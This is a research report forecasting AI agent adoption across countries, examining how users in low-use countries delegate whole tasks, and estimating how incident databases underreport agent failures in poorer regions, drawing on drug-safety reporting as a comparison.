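There is little direct evidence on how subscription prices affect adoption. Microsoft's adoption figures include free products and still show far more AI use in the Global North than in the Global South, so the price of a plan probably isn't the main cause of the gap in chatbot use.

Price is likely to matter more for agents than for chatbots, because agents use more computing per user. Johnston and colleagues found that under 1% of users on personal plans produced 16.5% of output through Codex, which implies that each of them generated at least 20 times as much there as the average user did in ChatGPT. Developers may be slow to offer that much computing for free. A $20 monthly plan would cost 0.5% of a $4,000 monthly wage but 10% of a $200 one. A forecaster should compare the local price with the median wage and check whether the free plan lets an agent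 act on accounts or only chat.

The spread of DeepSeek is the best available evidence of how making a chatbot free affects adoption. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's popularity in Africa partly to its chatbot being free and not requiring a credit card. However, Chinese companies including Huawei also promoted it there, and American services face restrictions in Russia, Iran and Cuba. Few people adopted it in Israel or South Korea, where they already had products that suited them. Being free seems to help most where the alternatives are poor, but these cases can't show how much of DeepSeek's adoption is due to price.

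Electricity and internet access explain more. The first two columns below come from Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026. The other columns show what share of people at each stage reach the next, and how much of the North–South ratio in AI use arises at that step.

| | North | South | North, share of previous stage | South, share of previous stage | Part of the divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
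| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 98% | 89% | 17% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 92% | 74% | 37% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 78% | 73% | 10% |
| Use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 39% | 32% | 35% |

Just over half of the divide arises before people get online. About a third remains among people with basic digital skills, and language, price and occupation could explain that part. The split is approximate because it assumes everyone at one stage has passed through the earlier ones, and because Microsoft used internet access to estimate AI use.

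### Language

AI models learn mostly from online text, so they give worse answers in languages with little of it. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir et al., 2025) tests whether this reduces adoption. It classifies each country by its dominant language and compares AI use in 2025 after adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age structure.

Adoption was 9.9% in countries with a low-resource language and 21.3% elsewhere. Income and the other controls accounted for most of that difference, leaving a gap of about 2.1 percentage points. Without the language disadvantage, adoption in the low-resource-language countries would have been about 12% instead of 10%. The shortfall is 21% of the actual rate (95% confidence interval 4% to 38%).

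The evidence for a language effect is decent but not strong. Four statistical methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, but two of the confidence intervals just included zero. The classification of countries is also crude. It counts Benin as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although French is the official language of both. Many people in Benin speak French poorly or not at all, so errors like this could hide part of the true effect.

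Growth in Asia offers a second kind of evidence, because models improved in Asian languages within a few years. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100, according to Microsoft. On a standard knowledge test, GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan.

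The United States is a rough comparison because its users had little to gain from better Korean or Japanese. Adoption there grew by 19% over the same period. If the three Asian countries' growth beyond 19% came entirely from models getting better at their languages, that improvement would account for 15 to 24 percentage points of their growth.

The true contribution of language is probably smaller. Microsoft also credits South Korea's growth to government policy and to a craze for AI images in the style of Studio Ghibli, which brought in millions of new users. In Japan, the timing fits poorly because GPT-4o had closed much of the gap with English by August 2024, well over a year before use jumped in early 2026. The link is weaker still for Thailand, since the multilingual test Microsoft cites doesn't include Thai. Korean, Japanese and Thai are not low-resource languages, so growth in these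 countries doesn't prove that speakers of Amharic or Khmer will follow soon.

Working in a local language is harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent filing a tax return has to deal with the tax office's own forms and error messages. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to tests of whether agents can complete tasks on local websites than to AI models' exam scores.

### Occupation, age and workplace

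Within a country, a person's job is one of the strongest predictors of AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% of workers used generative AI at work, with national rates ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. The rate was 1.5% among workers in the fifth of jobs least suited to AI and nearly 25% among those in the fifth most suited.

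Some of this difference reflects who holds the jobs. When Henseke compared workers in the same country with similar demographics, a one-standard-deviation rise in a job's suitability for AI was associated with 10.1 percentage points more AI use. Also controlling for education, computer use, workplace size and industry reduced the figure to 4.9 points.

Similarly, Anthropic found that among American states, a 1% larger share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs goes with 0.36% more Claude use per head. A state with twice the share of these workers would therefore have about 28% more use per head.

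*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures agent adoption by occupation, using instructions for agents that people publish on GitHub. Whether current AI tools can handle an occupation's tasks explained 44% of the differences in adoption between occupations, more than wages and education did together (35%). People who publish on GitHub are mostly technical, so the measure probably misses much ordinary office use.

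Occupation adds much less to forecasts between countries. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that agents could at least partly do 48.7% of the work in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, because poorer countries have more farm and manual jobs. Across 101 countries, this share correlates strongly with Claude use (0.86). They had expected middle-income countries to use AI less than their mix of jobs would predict, but the data didn't show this.

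Richer countries also have more office jobs, so the 0.86 may be largely an effect of income. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) controlled for income, internet use and region in a similar comparison and found a slight negative correlation (−0.12 to −0.16) between a country's exposure to AI and its Claude use per head. A sensible forecaster would compare countries by income and infrastructure, and groups within a country by occupation.

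Age also matters, though less is known about the size of its effect. Henseke cites studies from Denmark, Germany and several other countries in which older workers used generative AI less. Those studies cover workers, so applying them to pensioners is a guess. Men were also more likely than women to use AI at work (13.8% compared with 9.7%).

In Henseke's data, the link between a job's suitability for AI and the use of AI in that job was stronger for workers with a degree and for workers with a say in how their workplace runs. It was no stronger for those working somewhere with more than 100 people, and a likely reason is that anybody can open a chatbot on a personal account.

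Agent adoption may depend more on employers than chatbot adoption does. In the office occupations that Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño rated, 64% to 74% of the work involved systems, data or places that an agent normally couldn't reach. An accountant can paste a question into a chatbot without asking anyone, but she needs her employer's permission to connect an agent to the ledger. Small firms with nobody to set this up safely could adopt agents late, as could large firms with cautious legal departments.

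### Trust and availability

Trust in AI is a poor predictor of chatbot use. In a survey by the communications firm Edelman, cited by Microsoft, trust in AI averaged 32% in Western European countries, the same as in the United States. Yet adoption was at least 44% in Norway, Ireland and France, compared with 28.3% in the United States. Trust and use were both higher in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States: about 67% of people trusted AI, and its use was more than twice as common. Microsoft suggests that years of AI in Emirati public services built that trust, in which case high trust is partly a result of use.

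People may need more trust to give an agent their bank password than to ask a chatbot for a recipe. No survey cited here measures that kind of trust, but a forecaster could measure it cheaply by asking people what they would let an AI do without checking with them first.

If a company doesn't sell its agent in a country, people there may still adopt another one. The DeepSeek figures show that people who can't get American products often use Chinese ones. Forecasters should therefore ask whether any capable agent is available, and then whether local banks and government websites allow it. Open-weight models help more with availability than with access, since a bank can block any agent, whoever made it.

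### Barriers that are higher or lower for agents

As explained earlier, unreliable connections, lack of a payment account and lack of skill in checking results all hinder the use of agents more than the use of chatbots. Instructing an agent is also difficult. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports tests of two agents, Operator and Manus, with people who had never used one. Many were unsure what the agents could do, how much detail to give and what they themselves should do while the agent worked. They judged the results generously even when tasks failed, so early satisfaction surveys may overstate how many people will keep using agents.

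Other barriers could fall. A voice agent would suit people who read or type with difficulty. People could use an agent inside a messaging app without a computer and, if it runs on its developer's servers, without a steady connection. Cheaper models would let companies afford to include agent actions in free plans. Agents could therefore reach some people whom chatbots missed, but there is little evidence yet of voice or messaging agents doing so on a large scale.

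### A forecast for five populations

The forecast below is about whether at least 10% of each population will use an agent to act on a website, file or account in December 2028. Each population is everyone aged 15 to 64, except in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the forecast covers workers' use of agents for their jobs.

1. Project general AI use to the end of 2028, using log-odds as before.
2. Divide 10% by the result. This gives the share of AI users who would have to use agents.
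3. Judge how likely that share is. The starting judgement here is a 90% chance that at least 15% of AI users will use agents by then, a 50% chance that at least 40% will, and a 35% chance that at least half will. It assumes that developers go on building agents into ordinary chatbots.
4. Adjust for local barriers.

| Population | AI use, end of 2028 | Share of AI users needed | Probability of 10% agent use | Data that would decide it |
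|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 59–75% | About 15% | 90% | A national survey that asks about agents separately |
| Thailand | 20–29% | About 40% | 45% | Success rates on Thai websites and forms |
| Workers in Bosnia and Herzegovina | 11–35% | About 50% | 30% | A new survey of workers and of what employers permit |
| Kenya | 15–27% | About 50% | 25% | Whether agents on cheap phones can pay by mobile money |
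| Ethiopia | 8–15% | About 90% | 5% | Success rates on spoken tasks in Amharic |

The forecast for South Korea starts from an AI use rate of 40.6%, which IT之家 reported for the second quarter of 2026. The range assumes that AI use will grow between half as fast and just as fast as it has since early 2025. Even at the low end, it would be enough for one in six AI users to adopt agents. The main risk to the forecast is that banks and websites block agents.

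Thailand is the closest case. It starts from 13.4%, according to อินโฟเควสท์, and the same method gives 20% to 29%. The probability is slightly below the initial estimate of 50% because agents will have to handle Thai forms as well as Thai conversation.

The Bosnian estimate is the least certain because it starts from a survey taken in 2024. Henseke cites a rise in AI use at work in the United States from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. If use among Bosnian workers started at 3% and grew at that pace, it would reach 35% by the end of 2028, or 11% at half the pace. The forecast is a little lower than the calculation suggests because employers have to approve access.

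The forecast assumes a starting level of between half and all of the Global South's average for Kenya, and between a quarter and half of that average for Ethiopia. Both then grow at the Global South's recent pace. Microsoft's national estimates should replace the assumed starting levels, provided they aren't regional averages. Widespread mobile money helps adoption in Kenya, but the forecast gives more weight to the cost of phones, which hinders it. Ethiopia has low incomes and a low-resource language, and nearly every AI user there would have to use agents.

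The five forecasts aren't independent, because they share an assumption. All five probabilities should rise if developers put capable agents into their free chatbots in 2027, and fall if a serious fraud leads banks to block agents. Anyone who judges the forecast in 2029 should therefore check the order of the populations as well as the number that reached 10%.

### Leapfrogging or a long lag

In the leapfrogging scenario, a phone company or messaging app offers a cheap voice agent for familiar tasks, and agents spread as mobile money did. Agent use in Kenya could then overtake workplace agent use in Bosnia and Herzegovina. This scenario accounts for most of the 25% probability for Kenya.

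In the long-lag scenario, the best agents remain limited to computers and paid plans. Urban professionals adopt them, and later users get access long before agents are of much use to them. At the Global South's recent pace of AI adoption, a country at 1% today would reach 10% around 2035.

Several signs should separate the two scenarios before adoption figures do.

| What to watch | Leapfrogging | Long lag |
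|---|---|---|
| Where people start agent tasks | Mostly on phones, in apps they already had | Mostly on computers |
| What free plans include | Actions on accounts, with spending limits | Conversation only |
| Local-language performance | Agents finish real tasks by voice | Only exam scores improve |
| Who the new users are | Traders, drivers and farmers | More people in the jobs that adopted first |
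| Use three months after sign-up | Steady or rising | Falling, while registrations grow |

The evidence so far leans towards a long lag in adoption where models handle the local language badly. Misra, Zamir and colleagues found no significant change in the language gap between 2024 and 2025, although one year of data could easily miss a modest change. In the reanalysis of Anthropic's figures, Claude use in the median middle-income country grew by 14% from August to November 2025, against 22% in low-income countries and 26% in high-income ones. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the poorest countries fall furthest behind, but percentage changes can be large when there are few users.

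Thailand's growth is the best evidence for leapfrogging, but it concerns chatbots rather than agents. Local-language performance is probably the most useful sign to check first, because a developer can improve it within months and a cheap phone or free plan is of little use without it. A team could test it by having speakers of each language run a few dozen common tasks in that language on real websites.

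## Forecasting who will use agents differently

Populations that adopt agents late may also use them differently. The difference that matters most for oversight is how often people hand over a whole task, because that leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake partway through. Appel and colleagues found, in a million conversations from one week of August 2025, that people in countries where Claude use is low delegate more to it, even when they bring the same kinds of task.

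### Delegation in countries with low use

Appel and colleagues divided conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user gives Claude a task and gets a result with little discussion, or returns only to report what needs fixing. In augmentation, the user and Claude work through the task together, or the user asks Claude to explain something or check the user's work. The share of conversations classed as automation is the closest available measure of delegation.

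Comparing raw automation shares would be misleading. Coding made up over half of Claude use in India, but about a third worldwide. If people everywhere hand over code more readily than essays, India will have a high automation share even if Indians treat each task exactly as others do. Appel and colleagues removed this effect with a partial regression:

1. They calculated the automation share each country would have if its users automated every kind of task at the world rate. For example, if people worldwide automated 60% of coding conversations and 40% of others, a country with half its use in coding would have an expected share of 50%.
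2. They used this expected share to predict both the country's actual automation share and its usage index, and kept what the prediction missed.
3. They tested whether countries with more use than predicted also had more or less automation than predicted.

Countries with higher usage had less automation: each extra point on the usage index went with an automation share about 3.1 percentage points lower (coefficient −3.112). Singapore's index was 4.57 and India's was 0.27, which implies a gap of about 13 points between two countries with those scores and the same mix of tasks. If the regression used the logarithm of the index, as Anthropic's later work did, the gap is about 9 points. The p-value was below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The R² was 0.394, meaning that usage accounted for 39% of the variation in automation left over after step 2, which is a strong pattern across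 countries but a poor basis for predicting any one country.

The method also can't remove differences within a kind of task. A request to write a program might mean a ten-line script in one country and an online shop in another.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that countries with high use also scored lower on a separate measure, a rating from 1 to 5 of how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. This measure can differ from automation. For example, a request to translate a paragraph is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide.

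The comparison of autonomy ratings did not control for the mix of tasks, which weakens this replication. Users in low-use countries also brought Claude tasks that would take a person longer, and users tend to leave Claude slightly more decisions on complex tasks. This difference in tasks could therefore explain some of the higher autonomy.

Anthropic found no significant relationship among American states, perhaps because there are fewer of them and they differ less. In August 2025, use per head varied 2.3-fold across the middle half of states, compared with fivefold for countries. A similar relationship could exist among states and go undetected, but forecasters have no evidence for applying the international pattern to regions within a country.

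Forecasters should also compare countries only within a single edition of the data, because the share of conversations in which users handed over a task with minimal discussion fell from 39% to 32% worldwide between August and November 2025. The results also depend on which model sorts the conversations. When Appel and colleagues re-sorted their August data with an older version of Claude, the automation share fell from 49% to 45%.

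### Why people there might delegate more

Appel and colleagues suggest that early adopters in every country may delegate more. If so, countries where most users are early adopters would have high automation shares. In Anthropic's data from February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. But early adopters are not always experienced users, since a programmer in Tanzania who joined last month is an early adopter there but has little experience with Claude.

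Inexperience fits the pattern better. Longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks, and about 4 when it also controlled for model, purpose and country. People may learn through practice when to step in.

But the success figures can't establish that. People who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start, and those who found Claude useless had already left. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so an error that both it and the user missed could count as a success. Following the same people over time would help separate learning from selection.

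Inexperience is also unlikely to explain the whole difference between countries. Suppose 80% of users are new in a low-use country and 50% are new in a high-use one. To produce a gap of 9 percentage points, new users' rate of automated conversations would have to be 30 points higher than experienced users' rate. There is little reason to expect such a large difference in the share of new users, because Claude use grew at similar rates in low-income and high-income countries in late 2025.

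Price could also contribute. On a free plan with a message limit, five rounds of revision use five messages, while one complete request uses one. Someone who can't afford a subscription therefore has a reason to ask for everything at once. Comparing only free users across countries would test this.

Appel and colleagues also mention culture, but this explains little unless it leads to a prediction. A cultural explanation would be more convincing if the pattern held among people with the same plan, experience and language.

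Some of the apparent delegation may not come from ordinary users. Appel and colleagues noticed possible coordinated abuse in Utah, where the share of fully delegated tasks was much higher than average. They concluded that it wasn't driving their results, but abuse can distort small samples more. If a country has 200 sampled conversations and 20 come from scripts that automate everything, an automation share of 45% among real users will appear as 50.5%.

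Inexperience and price are the most useful explanations for forecasting because both can change within a year or two. If they explain most of the pattern, cheaper plans and more experience should weaken it.

### How the product changes delegation

Evidence from chatbots may not carry over to agents, because people delegate more when a product is built for delegation. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that users left Claude more decisions in Claude Code, its programming agent, than in its chatbot and Cowork, an agent for more general work. The average difference was 0.37 points on the five-point scale.

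About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating the same tasks more. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single instruction. Claude Code also runs more often on Anthropic's most capable models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions using the same class of model. Claude Code attracts different people, so the product may not explain all of that gap.

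Differences in which products people use can reverse the ranking of two countries by how much their people delegate. In this invented example, people in country B delegate more than people in country A within each product, but people in country A delegate more overall.

| | Country A (high use) | Country B (low use) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions in an agent product | 40% | 5% |
| Whole tasks handed over in the chatbot | 40% | 52% |
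| Whole tasks handed over in the agent | 80% | 90% |
| Whole tasks handed over in all sessions | 56% | 54% |

If a developer then adds the agent to its free chatbot and country B's agent share also rises to 40%, delegation there will reach 67% without anyone changing their habits. Forecasters should therefore estimate which products people will have before estimating how much they will delegate.

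### Purposes and languages

What people use AI for affects how much its output gets checked. A person can test code by running it, and a teacher may correct homework, but bad legal or medical advice can go unnoticed for months.

In Copilot conversations from 2024, Daepp and Slaughter found more schoolwork in poorer countries and more leisure in richer ones. Schoolwork was the main purpose for most users in two-thirds of countries, and it tended to displace other uses. Of those who ever used Copilot for schoolwork, 57.8% devoted most of their conversations to it, compared with 31.4% for leisure.

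Anthropic's November 2025 data on Claude match the Copilot data on schoolwork and personal use but not on paid work. Work made up a larger share of Copilot use in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.38 with income) but a larger share of Claude use in richer ones. Daepp and Slaughter suggest that people who use AI for their jobs may have moved to paid products where they could afford to, which would fit both results. If so, data from a single product would not show what a whole country uses AI for.

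High delegation in some low-use countries is less worrying while much of it involves code, because programmers can test the result. That could change as more people adopt agents. Americans asked Claude for medical guidance 1.29 times as often as users worldwide, and Brazilians asked for legal help disproportionately often. If new users in India ask medical or legal questions and delegate as readily as Indian programmers do, they will have fewer ways to find errors than the programmers have.

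Language makes checking harder as well. In the 2024 data, people rarely used a language other than English unless AI models scored at least about 65 in it on a multilingual knowledge test. Below that level, even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. The average score was 64.6 for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for the five African languages tested, which were almost absent from the conversations. Models have since improved in several Asian languages, so the old threshold is not a reliable guide to current behaviour.

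People who instruct an agent in English because it works badly in their own language usually have to check the result in English too. Anthropic estimated in June that reading Claude's output required about one more year of education than reading the user's prompt, and 1.7 more years when the output was an app or website. A person who can write an adequate request may therefore struggle to assess the answer.

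### Shared phones, voice and helpers

Some late adopters will use an agent on another person's phone, by voice, or through a relative or shopkeeper who operates it for them. There is little evidence on how people use agents in these ways, so forecasters have to rely mostly on older examples, such as shopkeepers who handle M-Pesa transactions and internet use on borrowed phones.

On a shared phone, an agent's warning about a permit renewal may reach the phone's owner instead of the person who needs the permit. The owner may also see that person's private documents, which could discourage people from keeping the records they would need to prove a mistake.

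A paid helper could check an agent's work better than most users. A shopkeeper who files 40 forms a day will soon learn which ones the agent gets wrong. But he earns more by working quickly, and the customer suffers the consequences of errors he misses. He would appear in usage data as a single heavy user who delegates nearly everything, and his 40 customers wouldn't appear at all.

Voice agents remove the need to read but make results slower to review. At 150 words a minute, a 200-word form takes 80 seconds to hear. Many people would probably accept a short summary instead, and an agent that entered the wrong date may repeat that date in the summary or leave it out. Forecasters should find out whether a voice service reads back important details such as names, dates and amounts before it acts.

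### Open-weight models where American products are missing

People who can't buy or use American products often choose DeepSeek. Microsoft reports that Chinese companies have also built it into telecommunications services in Africa, so some people there may use it without having chosen it.

Oversight works differently for DeepSeek's chatbot and its downloadable models. When someone uses the chatbot, DeepSeek can see the conversation and correct a fault for everyone at once, although a regulator in Minsk or Nairobi may have little influence over DeepSeek. When a telephone company runs its own copy of a model, only that company has the logs. The licence also allows the company to modify the model, so two services built on the same model may behave differently.

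Faults last longer in private copies because each operator has to install the fix. If 1,000 organisations run a faulty version and half of the remaining ones update each quarter, about 60 will still be running it a year later, probably those with the fewest technical staff. Microsoft notes that open systems can spread widely with limited oversight. However, a capable operator can test a private copy more thoroughly than a foreign company's service.

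DeepSeek's market share doesn't show how much work people delegate to it, since most of the evidence is about chat. Forecasters should ask who runs the model, whether it can take actions in users' accounts, and who keeps the logs.

### Anthropic's own staff

The heaviest users direct so many agents that they can't read most of what the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum.

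The six-to-one ratio excludes agents that run entirely on their own. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, explains that agents first outnumbered employees in March on a count that included both these and other agents. Anyone who treated the March and August figures as one series would therefore miscalculate the growth.

At a reading speed of 250 words a minute, non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department.

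| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent 40 hours just reading the output would get through about 9% of it. Much of it probably doesn't need a human reader, but someone or something has to decide which parts do.

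Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for human input took up 80% of the time in Claude sessions. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Some employees have agents review other agents' work or sort those agents' requests. Sorting matters because, as one engineer complained, agents raise trivial problems as urgently as serious ones.

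The published evidence doesn't show whether these methods work well. PyTorchKR reports that Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed agent-written and human-written code at similar rates. However, people reverse only the faults they notice. If 5% of human changes are faulty and reviewers notice 80% of those faults, they will reverse 4% of human changes. They will also reverse 4% of agent changes if 8% are faulty and they notice half of those faults.

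People may also become less able to check agents' work. Some employees told Anthropic that they feared losing the skills needed to critique code. Junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, so fewer people are learning those skills in their first jobs.

The finding that experienced users delegate less concerns the chatbot. Anthropic's staff do much of their work through agents built for long tasks, so their high rate of delegation does not contradict it. Anthropic, like OpenAI, also makes the product its staff use, so few other workplaces will reach these ratios soon.

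### What checking to expect

A new user in a low-use country and an Anthropic engineer may both hand over whole tasks, but the engineer has automated tests, logs and colleagues to help check the work. The table gives the most likely kind of checking in each setting. The rows for helpers and private copies are based on the least evidence.

| Setting | Likely use | Checking to expect | What it will tend to miss |
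|---|---|---|---|
| New users in a low-use country | Whole tasks, often on a free plan or in a second language | A look at the finished result | Wrong choices partway through, and wording they read poorly |
| Students | Schoolwork | A teacher marks the answer | Anything the agent did outside the assignment |
| People using a helper or shared phone | Routine forms and payments | The helper approves, and the customer may complain later | Errors that look correct on the screen |
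| Organisations running an open-weight model | Tasks the organisation has chosen | Its own logs and tests, if it has the staff | Faults already corrected in newer versions |
| Experienced chatbot users | Harder tasks with several rounds of revision | Corrections during the task | Mistakes in areas they have learned to trust |
| Firms running many agents | Long tasks in parallel | Automated tests, reviewing agents and human spot checks | Mistakes the reviewing agent also makes |

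At the end of 2028, people in low-use countries will probably still delegate more than others when using the same chatbot (65% chance), and may do so when using the same agent product (50%). They are less likely to delegate a larger share of tasks across all products (about 30%), because richer countries will probably have more agents. These probabilities are judgements. Developers could replace much of the guesswork by publishing each country's delegation rates, broken down by product, plan and users' length of experience.

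## Estimating where agent failures will be noticed and missed

How people check an agent's work affects which failures they notice. But a failure that one user notices helps others only if it reaches a record, and most never do. Four quantities determine how many reports to expect from a region:

reports = sessions × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

A session is one task given to an agent. The detection rate is the product of the last two terms. The table applies the chain to two invented regions over one year.

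| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 million | 2 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Failures | 10,000 | 400 |
| Share noticed | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those reported | 5% | 1% |
| Reports | 100 | 0.4 |
| Reports per million sessions | 1 | 0.2 |

The agent fails twice as often in region B as in region A, yet region B produces 250 times fewer reports. Having fewer sessions lowers the number of reports by a factor of 50, noticing fewer failures by a factor of 2, and reporting fewer of those noticed by a factor of 5, while the higher failure rate raises it by a factor of 2. Even after dividing reports by sessions, region B looks five times safer than region A. With an average of 0.4 reports a year, region B will also have no reports in about two years out of three.

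*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from harm to database into six filters. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. Biases at these stages compound. If 50% of cases pass each filter in one region and 40% in another, 1.6% reach the database from the first region and 0.4% from the second, a nearly fourfold gap.

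### How many sessions it takes to see a rare failure

If an agent fails in a share p of sessions, the chance of at least one failure in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 sessions has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 sessions. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of sessions needed for that chance.

The number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of at least one report is 3 divided by the product of the failure rate and the detection rate. Region A needs 3 million sessions, which it reaches in 11 days. Region B needs 15 million, which it reaches in seven and a half years, after the developer will have replaced the model many times.

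A lack of reports from region B is therefore very weak evidence of safety. After a year with none, a forecaster who knew the detection rate could rule out only failure rates above about 15 in 10,000, more than seven times the true rate.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but a tax office might redesign a form and break several hundred sessions in one day. People are more likely to notice such a burst than the same number of failures spread over a year.

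### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers who submit news articles and other documents for editors to review. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find incidents in a commercial news feed. By spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm).

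A small group of people and outlets supplied most of the AIID's early contents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that in May 2024 the database's eight most common sources were all American or British, led by *The Guardian*, and that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. According to *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (McGregor and Varela, 2022), all its reports were in English until August 2022. It then began accepting reports in 133 languages.

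The AIID had no country field in 2024, but a third database, AIAAIC, did. Agarwal and Nene found that 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents concerned the United States alone and 2.3% concerned India, so the United States had about 85 times as many incidents per person as India. Some of that difference arises because AIAAIC's country field can refer to where a system came from, and many systems came from American companies.

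Iradukunda (2026) reports in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* that African incidents made up about 1.3% of the OECD monitor and 4.2% of the AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. Low AI use explains part of these small shares. Bengio and colleagues put adoption below 10% in much of Africa, which has about a sixth of the world's working-age people. If 8% of working-age Africans used AI when the world average was 17.8%, they would make up about 7.5% of users worldwide. On that rough assumption, the AIID contains a little over half as many African incidents as use would predict, and the OECD monitor contains about a sixth as many.

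The AIID's share is probably higher because its editors search African news and fact-checking sites. A similar search of Balkan media quickly found incidents that local outlets had covered but nobody had entered in the database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 entries that the AIID added between February and April 2026, at least ten of which concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. One of the Croatian incidents dates from 2023.

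The OECD monitor can count incidents more than once or miss them. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the system collects articles for four days after an event and is likely to treat later articles as separate events. The OECD acknowledges the monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents. An older page, OECD's *Event Registry data*, described the news feed as processing 150,000 English articles a day. The current page gives the same number without mentioning a language, so it is unclear how much non-English news the monitor now covers.

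A collection built from other sources would show a different geography. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws on 8.8 million Chinese-language articles and on trending topics from platforms such as Weibo and Douyin. It still depends mainly on news, and it groups reports into incidents only if they identify an actor and an AI system, so it would not include a person whose benefit payment stopped for unknown reasons.

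Incident databases also record some kinds of failure much more often than others. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 57% of incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors. Only seven of the 109 entries in Atherton's roundup are operational failures of agents or similar tools, and most of those involve deleted files or databases, or a service outage. The owner of a deleted database will soon notice, but an agent's application for the wrong class of driving licence is easier to miss because the receipt looks normal.

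Even in the United States, news coverage captures a tiny fraction of some problems. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million American conversations. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for that year, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The 4 million is an extrapolation from OpenAI's figures, and most such conversations would never become news. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still have been about 40,000 such conversations.

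News coverage may be even scarcer by the time late adopters experience failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that individual incidents may attract less attention as AI becomes routine. For example, the first case of an agent mistakenly emptying someone's bank account will probably make headlines, but the thousandth, in a country that adopted agents four years later, may not.

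### What drug-safety reporting shows

Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades and have measured parts of it. National agencies collect reports of suspected side effects and send them to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. By October 2023, the organisation's African region, with about a seventh of the world's people, had supplied only about 1% of the reports (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025, *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*). Africans take fewer medicines per head, so the gap in reports per dose is smaller than the gap in reports per person.

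*The Burden of Adverse Drug Reactions in Africa* (2026) found nearly the same share, 1.02%, for 54 medicines whose effects vary with patients' genes. For these drugs, evidence from other populations is an especially poor substitute for local reports.

Few studies measure a detection rate directly, but *Does the risk of hypersensitivity reactions to iopromide differ by sex, race* comes close. It compares two rates of allergic-type reactions to iopromide, a dye used in medical scans. The rate was 0.62% in studies that monitored patients and 0.015% in ordinary reporting. If both methods counted the same reactions, ordinary reporting detected about 2.4% of them. The researchers attribute the gap to the way each method collects data. Monitored studies probably pick up mild reactions that nobody would otherwise report, so the detection rate for serious reactions is likely to be higher.

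Poorer countries sometimes report as much as richer ones. *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring* shows that the number of African countries meeting a minimum level of reporting on vaccine reactions rose from 7 of 47 in 2010 to 27 in 2019, a slightly larger share than in Europe. Richer countries still sent more of their reports to VigiBase. Menang and colleagues also found that many poorer countries collect reports but lack the procedures to analyse them, so a report can enter an official record without leading to any change.

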